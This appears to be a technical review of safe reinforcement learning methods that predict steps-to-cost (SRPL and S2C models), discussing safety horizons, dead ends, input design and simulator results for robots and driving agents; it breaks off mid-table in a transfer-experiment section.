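For long episodes, a designer could avoid most of the problem without a new loss function by leaving out every state within H_s steps of the time limit. States that were followed by a cost have to be left out too, since keeping only those would exaggerate the risk. With a horizon of 40 steps, this would discard about 4% of the states in a 1,000-step episode, but about 40% in a 100-step episode. For short episodes, the hazard likelihood would be the better choice because it uses every observed step.

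## How far ahead to look, and how finely

The designer of an S2C model chooses the safety horizon H_s and the bin width b, which give the model H_s/b outputs. The horizon limits how early the model can predict a coming cost. If it is too short, the warning comes too late for the agent to act on, but a longer horizon makes more labels reach past the end of an episode. The bin width limits how precisely the model can predict when the cost will occur. With four steps per bin, for example, a cost in five steps and one in seven fall in the same bin, so the policy can't distinguish them.

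Mani and colleagues use a horizon of 80 steps for the two Safety Gym tasks and 40 for the others. Their bins are four steps wide, which gives 20 outputs for the Safety Gym tasks and 10 for the others. They keep the horizon much shorter than the episode because they assume that near-term safety matters more and is enough to guide the agent. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use a horizon of 60 steps and two-step bins for driving. They based these settings on the earlier experiments of Mani and colleagues and did not test alternatives.

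### From steps to seconds

Forty steps can be a long or a short time, depending on how often the agent acts. Neither paper gives its control rate, but the simulators have default rates. The documentation of ALF, a reinforcement learning library, gives 0.1 seconds per action for the driving simulator MetaDrive. Gymnasium, a collection of standard environments, gives 0.008 seconds for a one-legged robot called Hopper, and its predecessor Gym gives the same for the two-legged Walker2d. At these rates, the horizons and bins cover the following times:

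| Task | Horizon | Time covered | Width of one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Mani and colleagues | 40 steps | 4 s | 0.4 s |
| Driving, Keswani and Bhattacharyya | 60 steps | 6 s | 0.2 s |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 40 steps | 0.32 s | 0.032 s |

How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on how quickly it can get out of danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that can only speed up or brake, which never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. If the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs to look four seconds ahead, or 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. At 30 metres per second, it needs to look 60 steps ahead.

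### Varying the horizon and the bins in a driving simulator

Mani and colleagues tested both settings on SafeMetaDrive, a task in which a car must get through traffic and every collision incurs a cost. With two-step bins, longer horizons raised the success rate and lowered the total cost up to a horizon of about 50 steps, or five seconds at the default rate. Beyond that, the results levelled off and then got slightly worse. They suspect that the larger number of inputs to the policy caused the decline, but this is hard to confirm because the horizon and the number of inputs grew together.

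With the horizon fixed at 40, narrower bins led to more success and lower cost. Narrower bins may also need less extra data than one would expect, because halving a bin's width halves the number of labels in it but not the number of collisions those labels come from.

These results come from a single environment. If the useful horizon for a car depends on how long it takes to brake, there is little reason to expect 50 steps to suit Hopper, where 50 steps last 0.4 seconds. Mani and colleagues use a horizon of 80 in Safety Gym but report no comparison with other horizons there. Keswani and Bhattacharyya chose a horizon of 60, which is in the range where the gains had already stopped.

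### When a longer horizon makes things worse

Ju and colleagues compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on their simulated four-legged robot, which acts 50 times a second. A filter corrects the robot's actions when the predicted safety is too low. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground, with noisy actions or with pushes twice as strong as in training.

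Every horizon made the robot more robust than it was without the filter. With a horizon of one step, the success rate tended to drop under stronger disturbances. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise and had the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. A horizon of 50 tended to do worse than 25 under the changed conditions. It earned less reward and in some cases also led to more failures. (The paper's list of settings gives the horizon as 5, which is probably a misprint.)

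Ju and colleagues give several reasons why long horizons are harder to learn, including noisier labels and more risk of overfitting to the training conditions. Suppose the robot walks normally until a random push knocks it over at step 200. With a horizon of 50, roughly the last 50 states before the fall get the label "unsafe", although nothing in them predicted the push. With a horizon of 25, only about 25 do.

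Since the network can't predict the push, it has to assign some risk to ordinary walking. With limited data, it may attach that risk to accidental details, such as a particular position of the legs. On unfamiliar ground these details can set off false alarms, and the filter then interferes with safe steps. To reduce the problem, Ju and colleagues give a failure n steps away a weight of 0.95^n in training, which is 0.28 for 25 steps and 0.08 for 50.

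A longer horizon also makes old data more misleading, because the outcome depends on more of the agent's later actions. If an early policy has a 2% risk of a cost at each step and the current one has 1%, their cumulative risks differ by 5 percentage points over five steps and 25 over 80 steps.

A long horizon may harm an S2C model less than it harms the critic in Ju et al., because the policy could learn to rely on the early bins and ignore the noisy later ones. The quadruped results are a reason to be cautious about long horizons, but they don't test H_s directly.

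### A track with no exit

The horizon also causes the limitation that Mani and colleagues illustrate with a long one-way track. Suppose the track leads to an unsafe state 200 steps away and the safety horizon is 40. Failure is certain from the first step, but for about the first 160 steps every state has the capped label of 40, so a well-trained model puts all the probability in the last bin, as it would on a safe road. By the time the warning comes, the agent can no longer avoid the unsafe state. Doubling the horizon to 80 would make the warning come 40 steps earlier, which is still too late.

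The agent needs the warning at the junction before the track, while it can still take the safe road. An expected discounted cost gives a better warning there. With a discount factor of 0.99, this expected cost is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, at the start of the track and 0 on the safe road.

This advantage depends on light discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the score at the start of the track would be less than one billionth. Some safety critics discount far more heavily. When Thomas and colleagues tuned several existing methods for comparison on four simulated robots, they tried safety discounts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and settled on 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, a fall that is certain to happen ten steps later scores only 0.006.

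If an SRPL agent uses CPO as its underlying algorithm, it still has CPO's own estimate of expected cost, which can reflect the danger on the track. The S2C model adds nothing to this estimate, and it may mislead the policy by making the track look safe.

### How long are dead ends in practice?

Mani and colleagues reply that such cases are "not typical for most embodied or otherwise high-risk agents". Some research addresses this question, usually under other names. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state a **dead end** if the agent can keep acting but will reach an undesired final state whatever it does. They write that many interesting applications contain numerous dead ends. The choice of horizon, however, depends mainly on how long the dead ends last.

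Thomas and colleagues assume that a failure follows soon after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, always within some fixed number of steps, H*. This is plausible when momentum makes the state irrecoverable. For example, a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop will hit the pedestrian within seconds.

Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and simulates short stretches of experience with it. Ten simulated steps worked slightly better than five. On the four robots, the method matched or exceeded the reward of the existing methods they tested, with far fewer failures. This partly supports the reply, but the agent could take account of penalties more than ten steps ahead, because the simulated steps also trained a value function, which can pass a penalty back to much earlier states.

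For Hopper, a horizon of 0.32 seconds may be too short. An object takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so a robot that has lost its balance in mid-air could be unable to recover more than 40 steps before it lands.

The same theory shows why long dead ends would be a problem for methods based on penalties. Suppose an agent on a doomed path earns the maximum reward r_max for H* steps and then pays a penalty C at every step forever. A safe agent might earn only the minimum reward r_min forever. For the safe path to be better even then, the penalty has to satisfy

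$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 6.5 if it takes up to 200, and about 23,000 if it takes up to 1,000. Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties reduced failures but slowed task learning. Long dead ends could therefore bring back the overcaution that SRPL is meant to prevent.

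*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) provides a test outside robotics, using the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A dead end is a condition in which the patient will die regardless of treatment. Of the 282 patients in the test data who died, the method flagged 2.7%, or about eight people, as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death. The false positive rate was 0.2%.

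Each step in these records covers four hours, so 48 hours is 12 steps, well within a horizon of 40. But the records cover at most 72 hours, or 18 steps, so the study could not have found a dead end longer than 40 steps. With a decision every ten minutes, 48 hours would be 288 steps.

The flags are also much weaker than proof of a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues raised them when, for the median treatment, one network estimated the risk of death at more than 25% and another estimated the chance of recovery at less than 75%. They warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends, and nobody can check whether another treatment would have saved the patient.

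So the reply is reasonable for cars and probably for many falling robots, provided the horizon is long enough in seconds. It is less convincing for slow processes in which the agent acts often. For example, a drone over the sea might have five minutes of charge left, which is too little to reach land. If it acts ten times a second, it will take another 3,000 steps before it crashes.

### Possible remedies

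A designer could extend the horizon without adding outputs by making the bins wider with distance. Nine bins, for steps 1, 2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on, would cover 256 steps, and a tenth output could stand for a later cost or none. Mani and colleagues also use ten outputs for driving, but these bins would give finer timing close to the danger. The entrance to the 200-step track would fall in the bin for steps 129–256. The distant bins would still have noisy labels, and many episodes would end before 256 steps. Both S2C papers use bins of equal width, so this remains untested.

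Another option is to give the policy both the distribution and a long-range scalar. Mani and colleagues found that a scalar did not improve CPO, but they used it in place of the distribution. They attribute the result to CPO's cost critic already capturing the same information. Adding a scalar to the distribution might help little for the same reason, although it would at least correct the impression that the track is safe.

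The choice of scalar matters. Fatemi and colleagues use one that doesn't fade with distance. The agent gets a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final state and 0 for everything else, with no discount. If Q_D* is the best achievable action-value under this reward, then −Q_D*(s,a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad ending after action a. On the one-way track it is 1 at every step. They then cap the policy's probability of choosing each action:

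$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If an action leads to a bad ending at least 80% of the time even with the best decisions afterwards, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. At the junction, it would never choose the track. In a small grid world where an agent in a dead end can wander for a random number of steps before it dies, the learned values identified nearly all the dead-end states before training had fully converged.

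This score contains no information about timing, so it would complement an S2C model, but neither S2C paper tests the combination. The score judges a state by what the safest policy could achieve there, whereas an S2C model judges it by the agent's own behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also use the safest policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, and they argue that judging a state by the task policy makes agents too cautious. Even with an unlimited horizon, an S2C model could predict a certain collision in a place only because the agent has always driven badly there.

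## Giving the prediction to the policy

An SRPL agent adds the S2C output to the policy's input and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It doesn't use the output to cap or veto actions.

### Extra inputs, same objective

An ordinary policy takes the state s as its input. An SRPL policy takes the augmented state

$$\tilde{s} = \bigl(s,\ \mathfrak{S}(s)\bigr)$$

where 𝔖(s) is the S2C model's list of probabilities. In the Safety Gym tasks, this adds 20 numbers to the sensor readings. The first layer of the policy network then computes

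$$h = \sigma\bigl(W_s\, s + W_q\, \mathfrak{S}(s) + b\bigr)$$

where σ is a simple nonlinear function and W_s, W_q and b are weights that training adjusts. If the prediction turns out to be useless, training can shrink W_q to zero, which leaves an ordinary policy.

The reward, the cost and the limit β stay the same, so Mani and colleagues could add the prediction to CPO, Lagrangian methods and off-policy algorithms without redesigning them. Earlier methods act directly on a prediction. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues lowers the DQN's target values, and the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues discards risky actions. In SRPL, a predicted 95% chance of a collision in the first bin neither reduces the reward nor blocks any action. The prediction affects behaviour only if the policy has learned to respond to it, so even a perfect S2C model does not guarantee safety.

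The prediction can also do harm, even though the policy is free to ignore it. At the start of training W_q is random, so meaningless predictions influence the agent's actions. Later, the policy may respond unhelpfully to the prediction. Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that CPO became more conservative with the prediction than without it.

Camera images need a slightly different arrangement. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and the layers that process images expect a grid, so there is no natural place for 20 extra numbers. Mani and colleagues first pass the image o through an encoder F, a network that condenses it into a shorter list of features, and add the prediction to that list:

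$$\tilde{o} = \bigl(F(o),\ \mathfrak{S}(o)\bigr)$$

### Island Navigation with the true distance to water

Mani and colleagues gave a policy ready-made safety information in the grid world Island Navigation to show that such information can help a policy at all. Leike, Martic and colleagues designed this environment for research on safe exploration (*AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017). Its grid has 8 by 6 cells, according to *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025). The environment reports the agent's Manhattan distance to the nearest water, the smallest number of horizontal and vertical moves needed to reach it.

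Leike and colleagues provided this distance so that an agent could avoid the water even while learning. The two agents they tested, an improved DQN called Rainbow and an on-policy algorithm called A2C, had no way to use it. Both learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times.

An agent trained on a single map can memorize a sequence of moves. Mani and colleagues therefore made four maps with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode. The agent saw an image of the whole grid and received a heavy penalty whenever it entered the water. The researchers trained one DQN agent on the image alone and another on the image plus the true distance.

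Both agents explored at first. The agent without the distance soon had low Q-values in every cell, and it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit ended the episode. It had no action for standing still, so this was the closest it could get to doing nothing. The agent with the distance had low Q-values one step from the water and high ones three steps away. It kept exploring and learned an optimal policy.

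One plausible reason is that "one step from water" means the same thing on all four maps. The agent can then learn about the shoreline on every map from a penalty on one, without coming to treat the middle of the island as dangerous. Without this input, the DQN had to work out from the image which feature of its position had led to the penalty, and it apparently lowered its estimates everywhere.

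The low Q-values near the water are only partly correct. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so a competent agent is as safe on the shore as inland. Only moves into the water should have low values, and at least one of the four moves from a shore cell is of this kind. The distance doesn't give the direction of the water, so the agent still had to find that in the image.

The experiment suggests that a single number can help a lot, but it leaves a gap in the evidence for SRPL because the input was the exact distance to the water rather than a learned distribution. The distance was correct from the first step, whereas an S2C model starts with random weights and has no examples of danger until the agent enters the water. The distance also doesn't depend on the policy. Once an agent has learned to walk along the shore without stepping in, an S2C model trained on its recent behaviour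 would put most of the probability in the last bin, although the water is still one step away.

An agent without safety information doesn't have to get stuck. Leike and colleagues' agents reached the goal without using the distance, although they had only one map to learn. Their Rainbow agent began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions to 1% over 900,000 steps, so it kept exploring long after its first penalties. A similar schedule might have helped on the four maps.

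### An input with no new information

The image of the island shows every water cell, so the agent without the distance could in principle have calculated it. The S2C output likewise adds no information to the state. For any policy π̃ that uses the prediction, there is an ordinary policy that behaves identically:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \tilde{\pi}\bigl(a \mid s, \mathfrak{S}(s)\bigr)$$

The best achievable reward within the cost limit is therefore the same with and without the prediction, if the policy network is large enough to compute the prediction itself. This is true even when some information is hidden, because the S2C model receives the same sensor readings as the policy. If the robot's sensors don't detect something behind a wall, the S2C model can't detect it either.

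Some other additions to the state do provide new information. Sauté RL, a method that Mani and colleagues use for comparison, adds the agent's remaining cost budget. This depends on the costs earlier in the episode, which can't be inferred from the robot's present position and speed.

The S2C output can only make a good policy easier to learn. It might do this in different ways, and whether the distribution itself matters depends on which.

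#### A useful feature, learned early

The time to a collision can be awkward to calculate from raw readings. A robot two metres from a hazard zone and approaching at 0.5 metres per second has four seconds left, and so does a robot at half the distance and half the speed. A policy network has to learn something like dividing distance by speed while also learning to steer. An S2C model learns this separately, from a label for every state. With a horizon of 80 steps, a single collision gives nearly 80 earlier states a label below the maximum.

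A DQN that updates each Q-value from the next state's value needs at least ten rounds of updates to carry a penalty back ten steps. S2C labels cover all ten steps at once. The advantage is probably smaller for algorithms such as CPO, which usually combine the results of many steps in their estimates.

Researchers sometimes give a network a quantity that it could calculate itself. *RL$^3$* (2023), a method for agents that adapt to new problems from their own experience, estimates Q-values with a conventional planning algorithm and feeds them to the policy network.

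Predicting how close an episode is to its end can help even if the policy never receives the prediction. *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) adds an output for this prediction to the agent's network. The output shares the network's earlier layers with the policy, so training it changes the features that the policy uses. A prediction trained this way is called an **auxiliary task**. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual argument for such tasks, that learning related things together leads a network to build features useful for all of them.

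With the auxiliary task, the agent learned faster and found better policies in a simplified version of the game Bomberman. It also did better in two Atari games and at controlling a two-legged walking robot, and did about the same in the other Atari games. Kartal and colleagues attribute the improvements to the denser training signal.

But their labels were crude. They first used the true length of each episode, as an S2C model effectively does, and saw no significant improvement. They then divided the number of steps taken so far by the average length of the last 100 episodes, which gave a label immediately. This label amounts to a scaled step count and doesn't depend on when the current episode will end, so the benefit may have had little to do with predicting the end.

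On one Safety Gym task, SRPL raised CPO's reward by about the same number of points with lidar, a laser distance sensor (5.2), as with depth images (5.7) or colour images (5.6). The percentage gain was larger with images because CPO's reward without SRPL was lower. Mani and colleagues conclude from the larger percentages that the S2C output helps most where features are hard to learn, as it should if it helps because it is a ready-made feature.

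#### Memory of older data

An SRPL agent based on CPO can benefit from collisions that plain CPO has already discarded, because the S2C model's buffer keeps them. The model's weights contain information about the past, although its output adds none about the present state.

A transfer experiment fits this explanation. Mani and colleagues trained an S2C model on a Safety Gym button-pressing task, froze the model, and gave its output to a new CPO agent, which learned a goal-reaching policy from scratch. The new agent learned faster than plain CPO, but it had the benefit of the S2C model's earlier training.

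Memory can't be the whole explanation, because SRPL also improved two off-policy algorithms, which already learn from the same replay buffer as the S2C model.

#### A steadier input

Mani and colleagues suggest that features based on many past policies change less from one policy update to the next, which makes training more stable. This could explain why a slowly changing S2C model works better than one that follows the current policy, but not why either would work better than no S2C model, since the plain state doesn't change when the policy does.

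Keswani and Bhattacharyya also found that a CPO agent's actions varied less under lidar noise when it had the S2C output, and they suggest that the prediction stabilizes the agent's actions. But the S2C model receives the same noisy readings, so for this explanation to hold, it would have to be less sensitive to the noise than the policy is.

#### A larger network

SRPL agents may do better because they have more weights. In *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network to predict a robot's next observation and gave its internal features, along with the original observation, to standard algorithms. The robots learned faster and performed better, although the features had nothing to do with safety and added no information. Ota and colleagues think larger networks and better features let an agent learn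 more complex functions of the state.

SRPL substantially increases the number of weights. The two-legged robot Walker2d has 17 observations and 6 actions, so a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,700 weights. An S2C model with the same hidden layers and ten outputs adds about 6,000 more, and its connections to the policy add another 640. Information that passes through the S2C model also goes through four hidden layers instead of two before it affects an action. Keswani and Bhattacharyya likewise compare their SRPL agents with agents that have no extra network.

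Representations that don't forecast costs can also help. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) feeds a learned representation of each state and action to the reward and cost critics, while keeping the safe learning algorithm the same. This improved both reward and safety, but only on some of the control tasks.

### A number, a distribution and older data

Mani and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on these explanations. They gave CPO one of three safety inputs. One was a scalar, the expected likelihood of entering an unsafe state under the current policy, in the style of the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues. Another was a distribution over steps to cost, trained only on the current policy's trajectories. The last was the standard SRPL input, a distribution trained on data from many past policies. Laid out by form and data,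 the comparison has an empty cell:

| Input | Data from the current policy | Data from past policies |
|---|---|---|
| One number | No improvement over CPO | Not tested |
| Distribution | Some improvement | Largest improvement |

Their discussion ranks the versions without saying how large the differences are, so it gives the direction of each effect but not its importance.

The left column is the most direct evidence that a distribution is better than a single number, because both inputs describe the current policy and only the distribution helped. The current-policy distribution improved CPO even though it used no older data and changed with every policy update, so neither memory nor steadiness was necessary. The improvement could still come from getting a useful feature early or from having a larger network.

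The scalar's failure does not rule out network size as an explanation. The scalar presumably came from an extra network too, but the policy received only one number from that network. Ten or 20 outputs give the policy much more of the network's internal calculation, whether or not they are accurate forecasts.

Some of the difference could also be due to the training method rather than the form of the input. Unlike an S2C model, the critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues is deliberately pessimistic and learns from its own estimates, and the scalar may have come from a critic trained that way.

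Mani and colleagues' explanation, that CPO's cost critic already captures the same information, is plausible with a qualification. CPO uses the critic to update the policy, but the policy doesn't receive the critic's estimate when it chooses an action, whereas SRPL gives the policy its prediction as an input.

Their explanation would also account for Island Navigation, where a scalar, the distance to water, helped a lot. A DQN agent has no separate cost critic, so the scalar wasn't redundant. But it was also free of errors, which may have mattered more. Giving a DQN agent a learned scalar would test the explanation, which predicts that the scalar should help.

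The two inputs in the bottom row of the table differ only in their data. The older data helped, which Mani and colleagues attribute to wider coverage of the environment and more stable training. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Training on the current policy's data but refreshing the policy's copy of the S2C model less often could help separate them, because it would make the input steadier without widening the data's coverage.

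### Controls that would settle more

The most important omission is the table's empty cell, a scalar trained on past data. Without that comparison, SRPL's success could be due mainly to its buffer, with the distribution adding little. A designer could easily test this by training the usual S2C model and giving the policy only the sum of all the bins except the last, which is roughly the probability of a cost within the horizon. The data, labels, network and update schedule would stay the same. If this agent did as well as one with the full distribution, the policy would not need the timing.

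Another useful control would train the same prediction only as an auxiliary task, as Kartal and colleagues did, and never give the output to the policy. An equal improvement would mean that the benefit comes from learning to predict costs, and that the policy doesn't need the prediction when it acts. This control is harder to run with CPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, because training shared layers on the auxiliary task would also change the policy's actions, outside that limit. An off-policy algorithm whose value network shares layers with the prediction would avoid this problem.

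A designer could control for network size by replacing the S2C model with an equally large network that predicts the next observation and gives the policy the same number of outputs. Any remaining advantage of the S2C model would have to come from what it predicts.

None of these controls would show whether a particular trained policy uses the prediction. To test this, a designer could shuffle the S2C outputs between states at random and leave the state itself intact. If the agent behaved as before, it was ignoring the outputs. A rise in collisions would be harder to interpret, because shuffling any input that a policy relies on can disrupt its behaviour, even if that input never made the agent safer.

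## Results in robot and driving simulators

Mani and colleagues compared existing algorithms with and without SRPL on seven simulated tasks. SRPL often raised the reward by a large amount, but its effect on safety was usually smaller and varied more from task to task. In the main comparisons, the S2C model and the policy both started from random weights, so the agent had no prior information about what was dangerous. Each result averages five training runs with different random seeds.

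### The tasks and their costs

| Task | What the agent should do | What incurs a cost | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen | Turn a pen to a target orientation | Dropping the pen | 0.1 |
| SafeMetaDrive | Drive a route through traffic | Any collision | 1 |
| PointGoal1 | Reach marked goals | Entering a hazard zone | 10 |
| PointButton1 | Press the right buttons | Hazard zones, moving objects, wrong buttons | 10 |
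| Ant, Hopper, Walker2d | Run as fast as possible | Falling over | 0.1 |

The pen task comes from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017). The base of the simulated hand stays fixed while its 24 joints move the pen. The agent receives the joint angles and the exact position of the pen, and it earns more reward the more closely the pen matches the target. Reward and safety are not independent measures here, because a drop ends the attempt, so an agent that drops the pen less often will tend to score higher even if it is no better at turning it.

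The driving task uses the simulator introduced in *MetaDrive* (2021). In its own safe-driving benchmark, each time step in which the car hits a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building adds 1 to the cost, so a car that scrapes along a barrier for ten steps has a cost of 10. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination.

The two navigation tasks belong to Safety Gym, and both use its simplest robot, Point, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards. According to Ray and colleagues, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the current one, so its reward depends on how many goals it reaches in an episode. PointGoal1 also contains a vase, which the robot may hit without any cost. PointButton1 is harder because the robot has to dodge moving objects and the wrong buttons can look like goals.

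Mani and colleagues changed the robot's sensors so that a model trained on one of these tasks would also work on the other. Safety Gym normally provides a separate lidar reading for each kind of object. They merged these into one reading that gives only the nearest object in each direction, along with its type. A hazard zone can hide a goal behind it, which may make the tasks harder than the originals.

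### Four on-policy algorithms

The on-policy comparisons cover CPO and three other algorithms. TRPO-PID is a Lagrangian method that adjusts the weight on cost with a PID controller, which responds to the size of an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. CRPO has no such weight and switches between updates that raise reward and updates that reduce cost. SauteRL adds the remaining cost budget to the state.

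For CPO, the results with and without SRPL were as follows. Cost rates are per 100 training steps.

| Measure | CPO | Spread for CPO | CPO with SRPL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 | ± 1,798 | 7,176 | +73% |
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 | ± 363 | 4,797 | −28% |
| Driving: success rate | 0.088 | ± 0.1 | 0.47 | about 5 times as high |
| PointGoal1: return | 6.25 | ± 3.28 | 11.63 | +86% |
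| PointGoal1: cost rate | 1.61 | ± 0.12 | 1.49 | −7% |

In the pen and driving tasks, the averages with SRPL are well outside the spread for plain CPO. In the pen task, the top of CPO's range for reward is 5,952, and the bottom of its range for drops is 6,304. The pen task is the best result for SRPL as a safety method, since the hand dropped the pen 1,870 fewer times than with plain CPO and also earned more reward.

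The PointGoal1 results are less clear. The spreads with SRPL are ± 2.28 for the return and ± 0.03 for the cost rate, so both ranges overlap with those of plain CPO. The return ranges overlap only slightly, between 9.35 and 9.53, but almost half of the SRPL range for the cost rate lies inside the CPO range. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference in return is about three standard errors and the difference in cost rate is about two. With so few runs, the difference in return is fairly convincing, but the difference in cost rate could be chance.

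The reduction in the cost rate is also small in practical terms. Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so the average training episode had about 16 steps with a cost under plain CPO and about 15 with SRPL. Averaged over training, neither agent met the limit of 10 per episode (a cost rate of 1.0), although the finished policies may have.

These figures don't look much like overcaution, either. On PointButton1, plain CPO earned a return of only 0.91 ± 0.70 but had a cost rate of 1.64 ± 0.06. An agent that retreated to a safe corner early in training would have earned little and incurred few costs. Some of the costs must come from early exploration, so the final policy may have been more cautious than the average suggests. But on the navigation tasks, SRPL may simply have sped up slow learning.

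Mani and colleagues report that SRPL also helped the other algorithms, all of which learned faster with it on every task. The safety benefit varied, with some agents coming within the cost limit sooner and others having fewer failures or lower costs. Without SRPL, TRPO-PID was about as good as CPO on the pen task, with a return of 4,809 ± 2,641 and 6,629 ± 445 drops. The spread in its return is more than half the average, which shows how much the outcome can depend on the random seed.

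SauteRL was best at staying within the limit on the two Safety Gym tasks, but not on the pen or driving tasks. Mani and colleagues attribute the weaker results to its extra input, the remaining budget. With a limit of 0.1 or 1, the budget stays the same until the first failure uses all of it, so the agent gets no sign that a failure is approaching. An S2C model, by contrast, can predict a higher risk before the first drop or collision.

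### Were the baselines strong enough?

The baseline's success rate in the driving comparison is low, at 9%, and TRPO-PID did no better, at 7.6%. Mani and colleagues had trouble training the on-policy algorithms on this task with their default settings, and found that training was more stable with a much lower limit on how far each update can change the policy. They set this limit to 0.0005, while the benchmark in *MetaDrive* used 0.01 for CPO. Smaller updates also slow learning, which may explain part of the gap. A comparison with a baseline that usually reached its destination would be more informative.

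SRPL also had more settings to tune. Mani and colleagues tuned the batch size and update interval of the S2C model, while the baselines mostly used settings from public code libraries. The library settings were already well tuned, but not necessarily for a cost limit of 10 or a merged lidar reading.

Results from other papers suggest that there was a lot of room for improvement on PointGoal1. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports a return of about 25 for a method called Simmer, twice that of CPO with SRPL, with a slightly higher cost rate of 1.77 on the same scale. Milosevic and colleagues got returns of about 18 after 3 million steps on a PointGoal task in a newer version of Safety Gym. Both studies used a cost limit of 25 instead of 10, which makes the task easier, and neither had to use the merged lidar.

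CPO has done relatively better elsewhere. On the six Point tasks with constraints, Ray and colleagues found that it earned about as much reward as PPO, which ignores costs, but exceeded the cost limit of 25. The stricter limit in the SRPL experiments could explain why CPO did so much worse there, which would fit the overcaution argument, but so could the different sensors and settings.

Low returns on the button task are less surprising because Milosevic and colleagues found that returns stayed close to zero on a button task with a wheeled robot, even after 3 million steps. The method that earned a return of 25 on PointGoal1 earned only about 2 on a similar task.

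### Off-policy algorithms

Mani and colleagues also added SRPL to two off-policy algorithms, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) and Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), and trained them for 2 million steps on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. CSC, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, filters out actions that its critic estimates to be risky. CVPO computes an improved distribution over actions that satisfies the cost limit, then trains the policy to match it.

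Without SRPL, CSC stayed within the limit more reliably but earned less reward, and CVPO learned considerably faster. SRPL made both learn faster, and they reached returns similar to or higher than those of CPO with SRPL. The S2C output evidently helped CSC even though CSC already filters actions with a learned estimate of risk.

Mani and colleagues describe these gains as faster learning and do not claim that SRPL reduced the costs of either algorithm. They report CVPO results only for Safety Gym because they could not get it to train stably on the pen task or on Ant after a limited search for better settings.

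### Trading reward for safety

At a single cost limit, one algorithm may get a higher return than another just because it takes more risks. Mani and colleagues therefore repeated the training at several levels of strictness on the pen task and on Ant, a four-legged robot. They varied the cost limit for CPO and the starting value of the Lagrangian weight on cost for CSC. They plotted each agent's final return against its total failures during training.

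Making the safety requirement stricter reduced both failures and return for every agent. But at the same number of failures, agents with SRPL generally got higher returns than those without it, and this advantage grew as the requirement became stricter.

That last result supports the argument about overcaution better than the gains on PointGoal1 do. If heavy early penalties stop an agent from learning, a method that counters this should help most where the penalties are heaviest. But the result also fits other explanations. For example, failures are rarer under strict settings, so it may matter more that the S2C model's buffer keeps them for longer than CPO does.

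SRPL did not remove the problem altogether. Mani and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 on the pen and walking tasks because agents learned nothing at 0, and they used the same limit for the algorithms with SRPL. They do not report that SRPL made learning possible at 0, which would have been the most striking result in the paper.

### Walking robots

The three walking tasks use only CPO and CRPO. The benefit of SRPL depended on both the robot and the algorithm:

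| Robot | Effect of adding SRPL to CPO | Effect of adding SRPL to CRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Higher return, slightly fewer falls | Similar return, far fewer falls |
| Hopper | Fewer falls | Highest return and fewest falls of all four agents |
| Walker2d | Highest return of all four agents | As many falls as CPO with SRPL |

On Ant, CRPO had a much higher return than CPO but fell more often. Adding SRPL reduced CRPO's falls and raised CPO's return. One would hope for this result, since SRPL only adds information about danger to the policy's input, and the policy learns how to use it. A penalty would more likely have made both algorithms more cautious.

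In a caption, Mani and colleagues describe the SRPL agents as consistently better in both safety and learning speed. In the accompanying text, they claim only a consistent improvement in one or the other, which is closer to the results in the table. On Hopper, for instance, they credit SRPL with making CPO safer but don't mention a higher return.

The Hopper results are also a little surprising, because SRPL helped even though a safety horizon of about 0.32 seconds may be too short for this robot. Perhaps many of Hopper's falls start with a mistake that it can still correct within a third of a second, or the agent benefited from something other than the warning.

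### Transfer from buttons to goals

Ray and colleagues suggested testing whether safe behaviour carries over to a new environment by changing either the task or the safety requirements while keeping the other fixed. Mani and colleagues changed both by training on PointButton1 and then moving to PointGoal1.

In the first set of experiments they transferred only the S2C model and trained a new CPO policy from scratch. They compared a frozen S2C model, which kept its old weights, with one that continued to learn on the new task:

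| S2C model | Result on PointGoal1 |
|---|---|
| None (plain CPO) | Slowest to learn and to meet the cost limit |
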